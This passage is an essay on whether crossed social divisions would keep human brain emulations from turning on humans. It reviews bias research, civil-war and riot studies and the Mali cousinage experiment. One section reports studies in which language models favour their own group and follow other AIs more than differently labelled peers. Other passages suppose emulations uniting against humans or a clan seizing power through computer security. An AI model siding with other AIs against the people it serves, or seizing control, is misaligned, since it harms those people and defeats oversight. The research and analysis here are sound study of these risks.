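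Two further studies measured closeness to other humans more directly. In the first, people who wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce put about one more human group in the same box as themselves than did people who wrote about breakfast or a time they felt anxious. But they were no less prejudiced overall. In the second, participants who read about robots felt closer to humanity and rated other groups about 5 points higher, and the effect was similar for White, Black and Hispanic participants. However, the passage told them to "consider how you might feel about other humans" if robots became more common, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

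The two remaining studies add little. Participants who read that robots were here to stay were slightly less prejudiced than those who read that robots were a fad. In a survey of 181 people, those more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against other humans. But before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer, which tends to create a negative correlation between answers about robots and those about humans.

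Evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. Jackson and colleagues also gathered data from 37 countries and found that prejudice rose more in those that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how competition for jobs strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots unite people when seen as a social group and divide people when seen as an economic change. Emulations would be both. Humans might quarrel over the remaining jobs at first, then stop once those jobs were gone.

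If the uniting effect is real, it could weaken the crossed divisions that are supposed to protect humans. Suppose a city's Catholics and Protestants each include humans and emulations. A human Catholic then has a reason to stand by an emulation who shares her faith. But if the arrival of emulations convinces her that being human matters more than being Catholic, she will feel closer to human Protestants and may feel less loyalty to that emulation, even though they still belong to the same church. Emulations who quarrel with each other would also find it harder to recruit one group of humans against another.

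Rival clans of emulations could likewise unite against humans, but none of the six studies tested machines in this way. The studies also focused on prejudice against other humans, and people can grow closer to one another without becoming more hostile to outsiders. The average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Emulations might also contrast less with humans than robots do, because they would remember eating and might still pray. But a machine that resembles people will not necessarily make humans kinder to each other. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) describes research by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill on how emotionally intelligent AI can lead customers to dehumanise and mistreat human staff. They advise emphasising how AI differs from people. That might help the staff, but in a society with emulations it would also sharpen the boundary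 between them and humans.

### How language models treat humans

Language models let researchers measure bias in the other direction. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted the original minimal group experiments for 64 agents, all running on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. Each agent had the persona of a middle-school student and divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave both recipients the same number of points, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the first and less to the second. When the two recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

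With two groups of agents, the bias was large. The average choice between an insider and an outsider was 4.7, 4.2 or 2.8, depending on how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average was always between 6.5 and 6.9. In one trial, an agent gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, explaining that it wanted to support its own group.

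The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, which aligned the group division with the human–machine boundary. The bias disappeared. The average choice was between 6.7 and 7.0, about the same as when both recipients came from one group. A strong bias here would have supported Caplan's fear. Wang and colleagues think that language models learn favouritism from human writing but also learn a separate norm about how to treat humans, which limits that favouritism.

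*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in 12 other models. Part of the motivation was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents reportedly came to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". The researchers gave each model questions with one correct answer and showed it seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. Without group labels, models abandoned their own judgement for the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows the results with labels.

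| How the researchers divided participants | All seven shared the model's label | All seven had the other label |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or green group, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models followed other AIs more often than they followed unlabelled participants. They heavily discounted a group distinguished only by a colour, but did not significantly discount humans. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have taught models to defer to humans, or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, which would make the human and unlabelled conditions nearly the same.

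Another result gives less reason to hope that a few dissenting humans could change emulations' minds. When a wrong majority shared the model's label, models followed it 16.7% of the time if nobody dissented, but 21.4% of the time if one participant with a different label gave the correct answer. These figures are averages over all three kinds of label, and the increase was smallest when the dissenter was human. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, which had no group labels, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

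When the researchers told models to reason before answering, they followed unlabelled majorities only 6.7% of the time, and most of the group effects disappeared. An emulation that had a subjective hour to think between a human's sentences might also rely less on labels, but it might spend that hour discussing the matter with other emulations.

The models' restraint towards humans is weak evidence about emulations. If it comes from being rewarded in training for helping humans, a copied brain would have it only if the original did. Employers could get similar restraint by copying only docile people, as Caplan expected, but then docility would protect humans regardless of any divisions among the emulations.

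Neither research team combined another group membership with the division between AIs and humans, so their experiments don't directly test the crossed firm. A closer test would put AIs and humans in both the blue group and the green group, then see whether a model sided with a blue human or a green AI. Since the colours affected the models more than the word "human" did, colour might well matter more than whether someone is an AI or a human, as team did in Fraune's game.

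## Evidence from countries and parties where divisions cross or line up

Political scientists have compared countries, districts and parties to see whether crossed divisions restrain citizens from harming one another. Citizens can take an opponent's house, which players in Fraune's noise game could not, so the stakes are much closer to the ones Caplan worried about. But researchers can rarely decide who belongs to which group, which makes it hard to tell causes from effects.

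### Civil wars

In Sri Lanka, most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu, so the ethnic and religious divisions line up. India's Muslims differ from Hindus in religion, but in almost every state they speak the same regional language as their Hindu neighbours. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016), in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, use the two countries to illustrate aligned and crossed divisions. Sri Lanka fought a civil war for a quarter of a century. India has also had a lot of violence, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that crossed divisions reduce conflict, but researchers can make the same comparison across many countries.

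Earlier statistical studies had mostly counted groups. Their usual measure, ethnic fractionalization, is the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. It rises as a population splits into more and smaller groups, which is roughly the effect Madison hoped a large republic would have. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), the political scientist Joel Selway judged these studies inconclusive. His *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (2011) gives an example that suggests why. One country has two ethnic groups that differ in religion and class and live in different regions. Another has many ethnic groups that share a religion and live in every region and class. The second country is more fractionalized, but in the first, every division separates the same two groups, which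 could become the two sides in a civil war.

Selway used national opinion survey data on people's ethnicity, religion, region and income to build an index of how much social divisions cross. The index is 0 when a person's ethnic group perfectly predicts, say, their religion, and 1 when it doesn't help predict it at all. In the 2010 article, the crossing of ethnicity with religion predicted civil war once Selway allowed its effect to vary with ethnic fractionalization. Measures of a single division mostly did not predict civil war.

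*Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (Gubler and Selway, 2012) extended the comparison to class and region, using data from 102 countries. It found that civil war was, on average, nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. In an invented example, if a country with aligned divisions had a 2.4% chance of civil war in a given year, one with crossed divisions would have about a 0.2% chance.

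They explain the difference by how hard it is for a rebel leader to organise a rebellion. Suppose nearly everyone in a poor ethnic group lives in one province. A recruiter can point to the poverty around them and blame the richer group that runs the country. Neighbours all belong to the group, so they can shun anyone who refuses to join, and messages travel quickly among them. If some of the group are rich and many live among other peoples, the recruiter's story is harder to believe, refusing is safer and organising is slower.

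In Hanson's scenario, emulations would be easy to recruit because they would differ from humans in wealth and live apart from them, so class and region would both line up with the divide between emulations and humans. Only religion would cut across it at first, because copies would inherit their originals' faith. The study has no comparable figure for a nested division. Its index measures whether every ethnic group includes both rich and poor, but not whether a group has internal feuds.

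Other research supports the finding on class. *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (Selway 2017) reviews 51 studies of inequality between groups, which is low when class cuts across ethnicity and high when the two line up. Every cross-national study of how civil wars begin found that such inequality raised the risk. Inequality between individuals predicts conflict much less reliably. A 1989 review by Mark Lichbach covered 43 studies of it and found that some linked it to more conflict, some to less and some to neither. Economic inequality seems to be most dangerous when rich and poor belong to different ethnic groups. *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (Østby 2008) suggests that it then gives the poorer group both a grievance and a reason to stick together.

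The richer group may also be the aggressor. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) found that in very unequal countries, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the national average. Humans who feared for their property might therefore start the fighting.

Power matters as well as money. According to Selway, groups shut out of government are also more likely to rebel, and being shut out of universities may have a similar effect, because a group's future leaders never get to know those of other groups. Emulations could have this problem even if universities admitted them, because employers might train one emulation and copy it a million times, in which case only the original would have sat in a classroom with humans.

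Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, and they may differ in many other ways that the statistics miss. Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that, among countries with similar incomes per person, discrimination against minority religions or languages did not predict civil war. This undermines explanations based on grievance alone, but it is less of a problem for Gubler and Selway's, which also depends on whether rebels can organise.

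A larger problem with applying these results to emulations is that civil wars nearly always begin with a minority that feels disadvantaged, while in Caplan's scenario the danger comes from the majority. Majorities often attack minorities in riots, and the evidence on crossing divisions looks quite different there.

### Riots in Indonesia

After the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, fighting between Muslims and Christians killed thousands of people in Indonesia. About 87% of Indonesians are Muslim and 10% Christian, but the two groups' relative numbers and wealth vary greatly from place to place. Gubler and colleagues counted violent incidents between the groups, and the resulting deaths, in 246 districts from 1997 to 2014, using a database compiled from more than 120 local news sources. The incidents included small provocations, such as throwing a severed pig's head into a mosque. Most districts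 had no incidents, but one had 542.

The researchers took each person's religion, relative wealth and neighbourhood from health surveys. They used Selway's index to calculate how far religion was crossed with wealth and with neighbourhood, and had complete data for 175 districts. The table shows how many times as much violence their model predicts when crossing is higher by roughly the typical difference between districts. Some figures are calculated from their published coefficients.

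| Higher crossing between religion and | Where | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood (by 0.3) | Cities | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Neighbourhood (by 0.3) | Countryside | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Wealth (by 0.2) | Everywhere | 0.9 times | 16 times |

In cities, violence was more common and deadlier where Muslims and Christians lived in the same neighbourhoods. Where the two groups were similarly wealthy, incidents were no more common, but many more people died. Gubler and colleagues put the last figure in the table at 7.6, but their coefficient gives about 16, with a margin of error from roughly 5 to 50. So the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

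The researchers had expected riots to differ from civil wars in this way. A rebellion needs people who will leave their jobs and fight for years, while a riot needs a crowd for an afternoon. A poor minority competes for work only with the poorest members of the majority, but a minority as prosperous as the majority competes for every kind of job, so people of all classes may see it as a threat. If that minority makes up 10% of the population, as many as 90% could have a motive to riot. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, white people of every class joined an attack that burned down the richest black neighbourhood in the United States.

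The Indonesian district of Poso followed a similar course. Christians had held most government jobs there since Dutch rule. Muslims moved in from other islands, became the majority and won a growing share of those jobs. The jobs mattered a great deal because Poso had little industry. Muslim settlers also did well from cocoa, while local Christians kept to their traditional crops. Then the Asian financial crisis hit, and unemployment reached as much as 50%. In 1998, the two groups fought over who would become district head, a post that controlled contracts and civil service jobs, and large riots followed.

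Government employment in Poso was a crossed division in that both religions had people inside and outside it. But Muslim and Christian officials belonged to rival networks that each tried to get jobs for their own side, so working for the same employer didn't give them a shared interest. In the crossed insurance firm, the humans and emulations in Claims do share an interest, because they win or lose the bonus together. If they instead competed to be the department's next manager, and each group backed its own candidate, working together could make relations worse.

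Living in the same place may not help either. Gubler and colleagues think mixed villages are safer because people know their neighbours, while people in a city can share a building and still lead separate social lives. A cooking smell or a noisy wedding can then seem like an insult. Varshney had earlier found that Indian cities with strong ties between religious groups had avoided riots. Emulations and humans would be like these city neighbours, because a fast emulation could hardly chat with a human even if they shared a building.

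The Indonesian results also have weaknesses. The researchers compared districts over the whole period but did not track any district as its crossing changed. They could not test whether fear of a prosperous minority caused the violence. The relationships were statistically significant for 1997 to 2003 but not for the quieter years that followed. The deadliest fighting, which killed nearly 2,000 people, was in the mainly rural province of North Maluku, where most villages had only one religion. Selway also found that studies of riots in general disagree about whether inequality between groups increases violence, reduces it or makes no difference.

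Gubler and colleagues expect their result to reverse where the majority is poor. They think violence is probably most likely where a poor majority lives alongside a rich minority, because the majority has a grievance and the numbers to act on it. They had no data on such places, but the description fits Caplan's scenario. In that scenario, humans should be safer if wealth lined up less closely with kind of mind, for example if many emulations became rich.

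### Joking cousins in Mali

Comparisons between places cannot isolate the effect of adding a crossed division, but an experiment in Mali came close to doing so. Mali has many ethnic groups, but at the time its parties did not divide along ethnic lines, and a person's ethnic group did not predict their vote well. Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison suspected that an old custom called cousinage, or joking cousinship, helped explain this.

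Under this custom, families with certain surnames are allies. Many of these alliances date back to the Mali Empire, which lasted from about 1230 to 1600. When a Keita meets a Coulibaly, each may insult the other's intelligence, ancestors or diet, even if they are strangers. Bridges from Bamako's *What's to love about Mali* (2013) says they will then "get along like old friends". The Keitas belong to the Malinké ethnic group and the Coulibalys to the Bambara, so the alliance crosses an ethnic boundary. Other alliances link families within one group.

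Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, describes how the researchers used this. They filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech, then went through every neighbourhood of the capital, Bamako, asking people to watch one of the films on a portable player with headphones. They told most viewers a surname for the politician, which they had chosen at random to create a particular relationship with the viewer. A viewer called Keita might hear any of these:

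| Relationship to the viewer | Surname given to the politician |
|---|---|
| Same ethnic group, joking cousin | Sissoko or Konaté |
| Same ethnic group, not a cousin | Diané |
| Different ethnic group, joking cousin | Coulibaly or Touré, for example |
| Different ethnic group, not a cousin | Diallo or Cissé, for example |
| Same surname | Keita |
| Unknown | None |

Viewers then rated the speech, rated the politician's competence, likeability and intelligence, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him. Neither the speech nor the choice of actor depended on the surname, so the researchers could attribute any consistent difference in ratings to the name.

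In trials with 169 people, and then 47 more, viewers correctly identified the politician's ethnic group from his surname 75% of the time, choosing from more than 14 possibilities, but they were worse at recognising their cousins. Malians disagree about some of the alliances, so the researchers revised their list, which covered more than 200 surnames among viewers, to rely on alliances that nearly everyone knows. Dunning published the researchers' predictions before they had seen the main results.

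Dunning and Harrison concluded in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting* (2010) that cousinage, or joking kinship, helps explain why ethnicity matters so little in Malian elections. In their 2009 working paper, they reported that viewers of a politician's speech found his promises more believable if he shared their ethnic group and also if he was their joking cousin. Neither tie dominated, because each linked a viewer to some people the other left out. Hewstone and colleagues, by contrast, found that shared nationality did little to soften the religious divide in Bangladesh.

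The random choice of surnames makes this the best evidence in the field that a tie across a division can change political judgements. But the experiment measured only opinions of a stranger on a screen, and its sample included too few women. Cousinage also has advantages that a new institution would lack. It is centuries old, both sides recognise it, and people renew it with a joke whenever they meet.

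A tie of this kind would survive copying, unlike most things that could link humans and emulations. If a Keita were copied into a million emulations, all of them would remember that the Coulibalys were their cousins, though the Coulibalys might not accept them as cousins.

Cousinage did not protect Mali from every kind of conflict. Gottlieb (2012) notes that foreign observers praised the country as a stable democracy until the eve of 22 March 2012. That day, soldiers overthrew the government during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters in the north. Cousinage did not end the conflict between the army and the rebels, although, according to Bridges from Bamako, two people in a conflict end it at once if they learn that they are joking cousins.

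A coup is perhaps the wrong test, because it needs only a small group with weapons. A 1976 study of 32 African countries, which Selway describes, found that inequality between ethnic groups was associated with riots and communal violence but not with coups. Similarly, crossed divisions might make a mass movement of emulations less likely but do nothing to prevent a coup by a single clan that ran the computers' security systems.

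Survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan, which has had deadly violence between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks, are also less hopeful than the Mali experiment. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011) argue from these experiments that crossed divisions alone are not enough to make ethnic groups cooperate, and that much depends on exactly how the divisions are arranged.

### When a minority is worth having as an ally

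The size of the groups is one such detail. The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators drew without regard to who lived where. Daniel Posner found in 2004 that the two peoples had much the same languages and customs in both countries, but in Malawi they were less willing to marry each other or vote for each other's candidates. According to Dunning's summary of Posner's explanation, both groups are too small to matter alone in Zambia's national politics, so politicians appeal to them together as people from the east. Malawi is a smaller country, where each group is large enough to be worth mobilising against the other.

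A border changes more than the size of groups, so Posner had to argue against other explanations, such as different electoral rules and the influence of missionaries. If his explanation is right, differences between two clans of emulations would not determine whether they became rivals. Two clans that were each large enough to win power might compete, and one might look for human allies. A thousand small clans would have to combine to win anything, and being emulations would be an obvious basis for an alliance. Madison's remedy of more and smaller groups could then help unite emulations instead of keeping them divided.

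In Britain between 1688 and 1742, crossed divisions protected property. The government borrowed heavily to fight wars and used a tax on land to pay its lenders. Landowners therefore had a reason to vote for lower taxes and leave the lenders unpaid. But landowners disagreed about religious toleration, and those who favored it had allies in the lenders. According to a 2003 study by David Stasavage, which Gordon and colleagues describe, the Whig party held these two groups together through compromises over toleration, the royal succession and the land tax. Because lenders were confident they would be paid, Britain could borrow cheaply.

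The lenders were in much the same position as humans who had lent emulations the money to buy their hardware. Religion had nothing to do with debt, but it protected the lenders by giving some of the people who were paying a reason to want them in the coalition. The lenders also had seats in parliament and could refuse to lend for the next war. Humans who had lent all their money and lost their influence over elections would have much less to bargain with.

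### How divisions come to line up

Crossed divisions do not always last. *Crosscutting Cleavages, Political Institutions, and Democratic Resilience in the United States* (2021) reports that the two parties in the US Congress increasingly differ in race, gender and religion. Many of the divisions that once cut across party politics have weakened in recent decades, leaving Americans sorted into hostile camps. The chapter concludes that American democracy now depends more on institutions that force the parties to share power. Those institutions make it harder for one party to overrun the other, but they risk leaving the government able to do very little. Humans who could not count on crossed divisions might want similar protection, such as a veto over laws about their property.

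Sorting can begin without anybody changing their mind. The model that Gordon and colleagues used to test the coalition argument also has a weight for how much each issue matters, and a simple case shows what happens when the weight moves. Suppose that a city has three equally large groups: humans, slow emulations and fast emulations. They disagree about two issues, which the model treats as two directions on a map:

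| Group | Should fast emulations pay more for electricity? | Should emulations have the same rights as humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No |
| Slow emulations | Yes | Yes |
| Fast emulations | No | Yes |

The slow emulations agree with the humans on electricity and with the fast emulations on rights. The two groups whose views are closest form a government. If rights have a weight of 0.4 and electricity 0.6, the slow emulations are closer to the humans (a distance of 0.63) than to the fast emulations (0.77), so they govern with the humans. If a court case raises the weight of rights to 0.6 but no one's opinion changes, the distances swap and the slow emulations govern with the fast ones instead. The humans' distance from government policy then rises from 0.32 to 0.84.

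At that point only the coalition has changed. Full sorting takes further steps, which the model does not include. Humans who had worked with fast emulations on other matters now see their old partners in the party that opposes them on the main issue, and some leave. The new governing party has few human members, so it recruits through emulation workplaces and chooses emulation candidates. Human voters then see few humans in that party and move to the other one, which makes the pattern clearer to others. After a few elections, people can tell how someone votes from the kind of mind they have, and a dispute about electricity has become another dispute between humans and emulations.

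The collapse of the American Whigs in the 1850s followed the first part of this course, and also shows how politicians can delay the process. Gordon and colleagues recount that when the abolitionist movement grew in the 1830s, southern Whigs joined Democrats in passing "gag rules", which stopped the House of Representatives from considering petitions against slavery. Keeping slavery off the agenda helped hold the party together and keep national politics fairly calm.

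People in slavery, who had no vote, suffered for that calm. A party with human and emulation members would also be tempted to avoid a divisive issue. If its human members owned hardware and its emulation members lived comfortably, both might prefer not to discuss emulations whose owners could delete them at will. Crossed divisions can keep the peace among powerful groups by leaving out those without power, and the issue may cause worse conflict when it returns.

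### Does crossing prevent conflict, or does conflict destroy crossing?

In October 1999, Christians in North Maluku destroyed 16 Muslim villages, and about 16,000 people fled. A survey the next year would have found Muslims and Christians living further apart than before. A researcher who saw only that survey and the death toll might have concluded that separation had caused the violence, when some of the separation was a result of people fleeing.

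The twelvefold difference in the risk of civil war could partly reflect the same mistake. Opinion surveys are easier to run in peaceful countries, and many date from long after the wars in the statistics. Selway acknowledged in the 2010 article that surveys might leave out countries that had recently been at war, but thought his data went back far enough to reduce the problem. He also allowed for earlier civil wars in several ways, with little effect on the main results. This gives some protection against counting the effects of one war as causes of the next, but it does not deal with hostility that drives people apart for decades before the first war begins.

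This problem is more serious for some divisions than for others. People seldom change their religion or ethnic group, and Selway found that the crossing between the two had barely changed in most of the countries with more than one survey. War, however, can change where people live and what they own within weeks. The result for religion is therefore the least likely to have cause and effect reversed. The results for region and class deserve more suspicion, and the twelvefold figure combines them with the result for religion.

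In Indonesia, the same problem should have hidden the result. If riots drive people out of mixed neighbourhoods, the most violent cities should look less mixed afterwards. Gubler and colleagues found more violence in the more mixed cities, even though some of their surveys came after the worst of the killing. But other factors, such as rapid growth, could still explain both the mixing and the violence. A fast-growing town might attract migrants of every religion and also have more unemployed young men and fewer police.

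Governments can create this kind of confusion on a larger scale. A government that runs good schools, enforces contracts and hires from every group will tend both to mix its population and to prevent rebellions. The mixing would then get credit for some of the peace that the courts and police had kept.

National Affairs' *Differing Opportunity*, a recent roundup of social research, describes a study of Americans drafted during the Vietnam War. Military service made the politics of black and white Americans more alike and caused about 20% of the interracial marriages in the generations affected. Because these men had little choice about serving and mixing with other races, it is hard to argue that the military had simply attracted people who were already open to such mixing.

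Together with the Mali experiment, this makes it likely that crossing has an effect of its own, though probably one much smaller than a factor of twelve. Conflict clearly also destroys crossing. A country can therefore get stuck in a cycle where mixed groups keep the peace and peace lets them stay mixed, or in one where violence separates people and separation makes more violence easier to organise. Humans and emulations would need to build shared institutions before their first serious clash, and for emulations running at a thousand times human speed, a dispute that had lasted a year for humans would have lasted a thousand years.

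The Vietnam study also found that white veterans' politics did not change, so the convergence came from the minority. If living and working together had the same effect on humans and emulations, the few humans might come to think more like emulations while the emulations' view of humans stayed the same.

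## How speed, employer, original and hardware owner would divide emulations

The first emulations would probably have more in common with humans than later ones would. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects them to run near human speed at first, then shift early on to roughly a thousand times that speed. In 1994, he also expected the first uploads to work mostly alongside humans and to learn their jobs by watching them. Many of these emulations would have a living spouse or parent. The main division between the two groups would be that humans owned the hardware.

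In Hanson's scenario, emulations and humans soon stop sharing a pace and a workplace, and family ties between them probably weaken too, while emulations begin to acquire property. Whether a division is crossed, nested or aligned therefore depends on the stage. The table gives the most likely answer at two stages, with every entry inferred from predictions that nobody can yet test.

| Division | While emulations are new | After humans stop working | What could change the later result |
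|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Barely a division | Nested among workers, but slow retirees are on the same side as humans | Courts and funds that protect the savings of humans and retired emulations together |
| Hardware owner | Aligned | Humans and rich clans own, other emulations rent | Property law, and leases that give tenants a stake in their landlord |
| Employer | Crossed | Nested | Humans who invest in particular firms or cities |
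| Original | Crossed for a few humans, nested for the rest | Nested | Scanning many more people |

### Speed

Emulations could run anywhere from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, according to Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*. His typical figure is a thousand times human speed, partly because he suggests, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that office workers would run fast enough to fit a career into one doubling of the economy. He expects the economy to double about once a month, and an emulation's mind to become too inflexible for work after a century or more of experience. At a thousand times human speed, a century takes about five weeks.

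Hanson expects emulations' speeds to clump, partly because emulations who often talk to each other gain from running at the same speed. He adds on Overcoming Bias that those who often talk to humans would run near human speed. A few emulations, such as a banker with human clients or the captain of a supertanker, might work at that speed. But most emulations at human speed would probably be retirees, who save money by slowing down.

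The division between fast and slow doesn't exactly fit any of the three types, because it puts humans and slow emulations on one side and only fast emulations on the other. The division among fast emulations is nested. For example, workers running at 1,000 times human speed could feud with workers running at 125 times for what felt like centuries, with no humans on either side.

Slow emulations and humans would share at least an interest in political stability. Suppose a typical emulated worker runs a thousand times faster than a human, and emulation society has a revolution once in every thousand years that the worker experiences. Revolutions would be ten careers apart for that worker, but only a year apart for a human or a retiree running at human speed. For a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, they would be less than nine hours apart.

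Workers would have a selfish reason to protect slow emulations, because those who lasted long enough would have to slow down themselves. Hanson compares humans in an emulation society to today's retirees. He argues that workers don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. He concedes that emulations don't expect to become human, but says their own retirees would be vulnerable in similar ways. In his Econlib review, Caplan called Hanson's argument "much weaker than it looks".

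One weakness is that fast emulations could rob humans and spare their own retirees if the law distinguished between the two. Another is that most emulations at any moment would be short-lived spurs. Some spurs would retire to a slower speed, but others would end, and those would have no reason to protect retirees unless they cared about the rest of their clan.

Status could also push slow emulations away from humans. Hanson expects fast emulations to look down on slowness, retirement and anything associated with humans. Slow emulations might respond by siding with humans or by trying to show that they are nothing like humans. The Spanish job-training experiment suggests that sharing a stigma does not reliably unite people.

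Shared financial institutions could strengthen the alliance between humans and retired emulations. If the same pension funds held both groups' savings and the same courts protected them, fast emulations could not easily seize one group's money without taking the other's. Separate funds would make humans an easier target. This inference applies Hanson's 1994 advice about shared institutions to retired emulations, the one group of emulations that would live at a human pace.

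### Hardware owner

Ownership would probably divide humans from emulations at first. Humans own everything from which the emulation economy would grow, including land, shares and patents. In *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (2000) argued that running uploads would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Companies would therefore make most of the first uploads, and human shareholders would presumably own those companies. If emulations then spent most of their wages on hardware, they would be paying rent to humans. Class divisions would match the split between humans and emulations, as they match ethnic divisions in the countries that cross-national studies find most prone to civil war.

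The law could make this pattern permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights. It says there is a case for letting them hold property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. If emulations cannot own anything, humans own all the hardware, whatever else the two groups share. But the paper also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Letting emulations own property would therefore weaken one cause of conflict but also give more power to the group that humans fear.

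Governments might be slow to grant such rights. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about digital minds in general, including those that are not copies of anyone. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support civil rights beyond that. They gave a median 37.5% chance that the issue would become one of the five most contentious in US politics, though they disagreed widely. An emulation who remembers going to school with a voter might get more sympathy than other digital minds, though the survey does not show this.

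Once emulations could own property, some would become landlords. Hanson expects clans to buy large stakes in the firms where their members work. He also thinks a very fast boss could afford to own more of a firm, and in *Variations* the top clans slowly acquire a larger share of all capital. Humans and rich clans would then be on the same side of disputes over rent, though their tenants would all still be emulations. The clans would also have a reason to defend property in general, as Ines did once she had savings to lose.

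If poor humans sided with poor emulations, the division between rich and poor would cut across the one between humans and emulations. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets might or might not receive charity, so many could be as desperate as the poorest emulations. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth from rich to poor "regardless of their number or instantiation", meaning however many copies a person had and whether they were human or uploaded. A party with that policy could unite poor humans and emulation tenants against rich humans and rich clans. This would keep humans as a group from becoming the common enemy, though rich humans could still lose their fortunes.

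A tax on all emulations for the benefit of all humans would unite emulations by giving them the same grievance, however much their other interests differed. Hanson points out in a 1994 essay that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

Rivalry between hardware landlords could also give some humans and emulations a shared interest. Suppose Northern Compute and Harbour Compute both want to draw cooling water from the same river. If Northern wins, its human shareholders earn higher dividends and its emulation tenants pay lower rents, so both groups have reason to want Harbour to lose.

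The alliance would be weak if tenants could easily leave. An emulation can move by sending its mind to another computer, so Northern's tenants might go to Harbour. Long leases would tie them to Northern but also give it more power over them. Giving tenants some of the company's shares seems better, because they would gain from its success and still be free to leave.

Even a good balance of owners might not last. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes resources flowing increasingly to firms that emulations control. In an invented example, humans and rich clans earn the same returns, but humans spend 5% of their capital each month while the clans reinvest everything. Human wealth would then halve relative to the clans' in a little over thirteen months, which a typical emulation would experience as more than a thousand years. Ownership would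 best align some humans with some emulations midway through this process, when emulations owned enough to care about property rights and humans still owned enough to matter.

All of this assumes that owners can keep their property. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time were easy to steal. If thieves can take hardware from both emulations and their human landlords, shares and leases give emulations little reason to protect those landlords.

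### Employer

Firms that employed both humans and emulations would cut across the boundary between the two groups, as the insurance firm does when Claims and Sales are both mixed. This effect might be weaker than the staff numbers suggested, though, if humans and emulations did different jobs. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected programmers to lose their jobs sooner than janitors because early uploads would lack good bodies. A firm where emulations wrote the software and humans cleaned the building would be mixed, but with the separate roles that were associated with more bias in the first experiment by Marcus-Newhall and colleagues.

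In Hanson's scenario, even those human jobs soon disappear. He told MIT IDE that humans and machines can both keep many jobs if they are very different, because each will be better at some tasks. Emulations are so similar to humans that whatever makes them better at one job probably makes them better at most others. This similarity might help humans and emulations understand each other, but it would also push humans out of the workplace, the main place where the two could meet.

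Hanson thought some humans would have rare abilities that still earned good wages, and he predicted in the io9 interview that human servants could become status symbols among the rich. A human butler in an emulation's household would have regular contact with the emulation if it ran slowly enough, but the two would still be divided as servant and master.

After humans stopped working, rivalry between employers would be a nested division that could matter a great deal to emulations. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once. In the larger labour markets, he expects team members to socialise mostly with each other and to end or retire together. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicts that emulations would base their identity less on individual personality and more on membership of a particular team. The group that meant most to a typical emulation might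 therefore contain no humans.

Many of these teams would draw members from several clans, so divisions by employer would cut across divisions by clan within the emulation population. This might unite emulations, as marriages between Mundurucú villages united those villages against outsiders.

Humans would still own shares in emulation firms, which could give them a common interest with the firms' workers. If two engine makers competed for a contract, a human with all her savings in one would want its staff to win. But Hanson advises people to prepare for emulations by diversifying, for example through mutual funds. A human whose fund owned both engine makers would have little reason to care which won. She would benefit from low wages and high rents at every firm, which would put her in conflict with emulation workers everywhere.

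Hanson's advice is sound for each investor, since wages would collapse and any one firm might fail. But if everyone followed it, humans would become a single class of investors facing a single class of workers. This is an inference that Hanson does not discuss.

One compromise would be for each human region to invest in many firms but only one emulation city. If different regions invested in rival cities, each city would have human allies with a financial stake in it. Reason lists conflict between rival emulation cities among the dangers of Hanson's scenario, and those humans would risk being drawn into the cities' wars, which could begin and end before they heard about them.

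### Original

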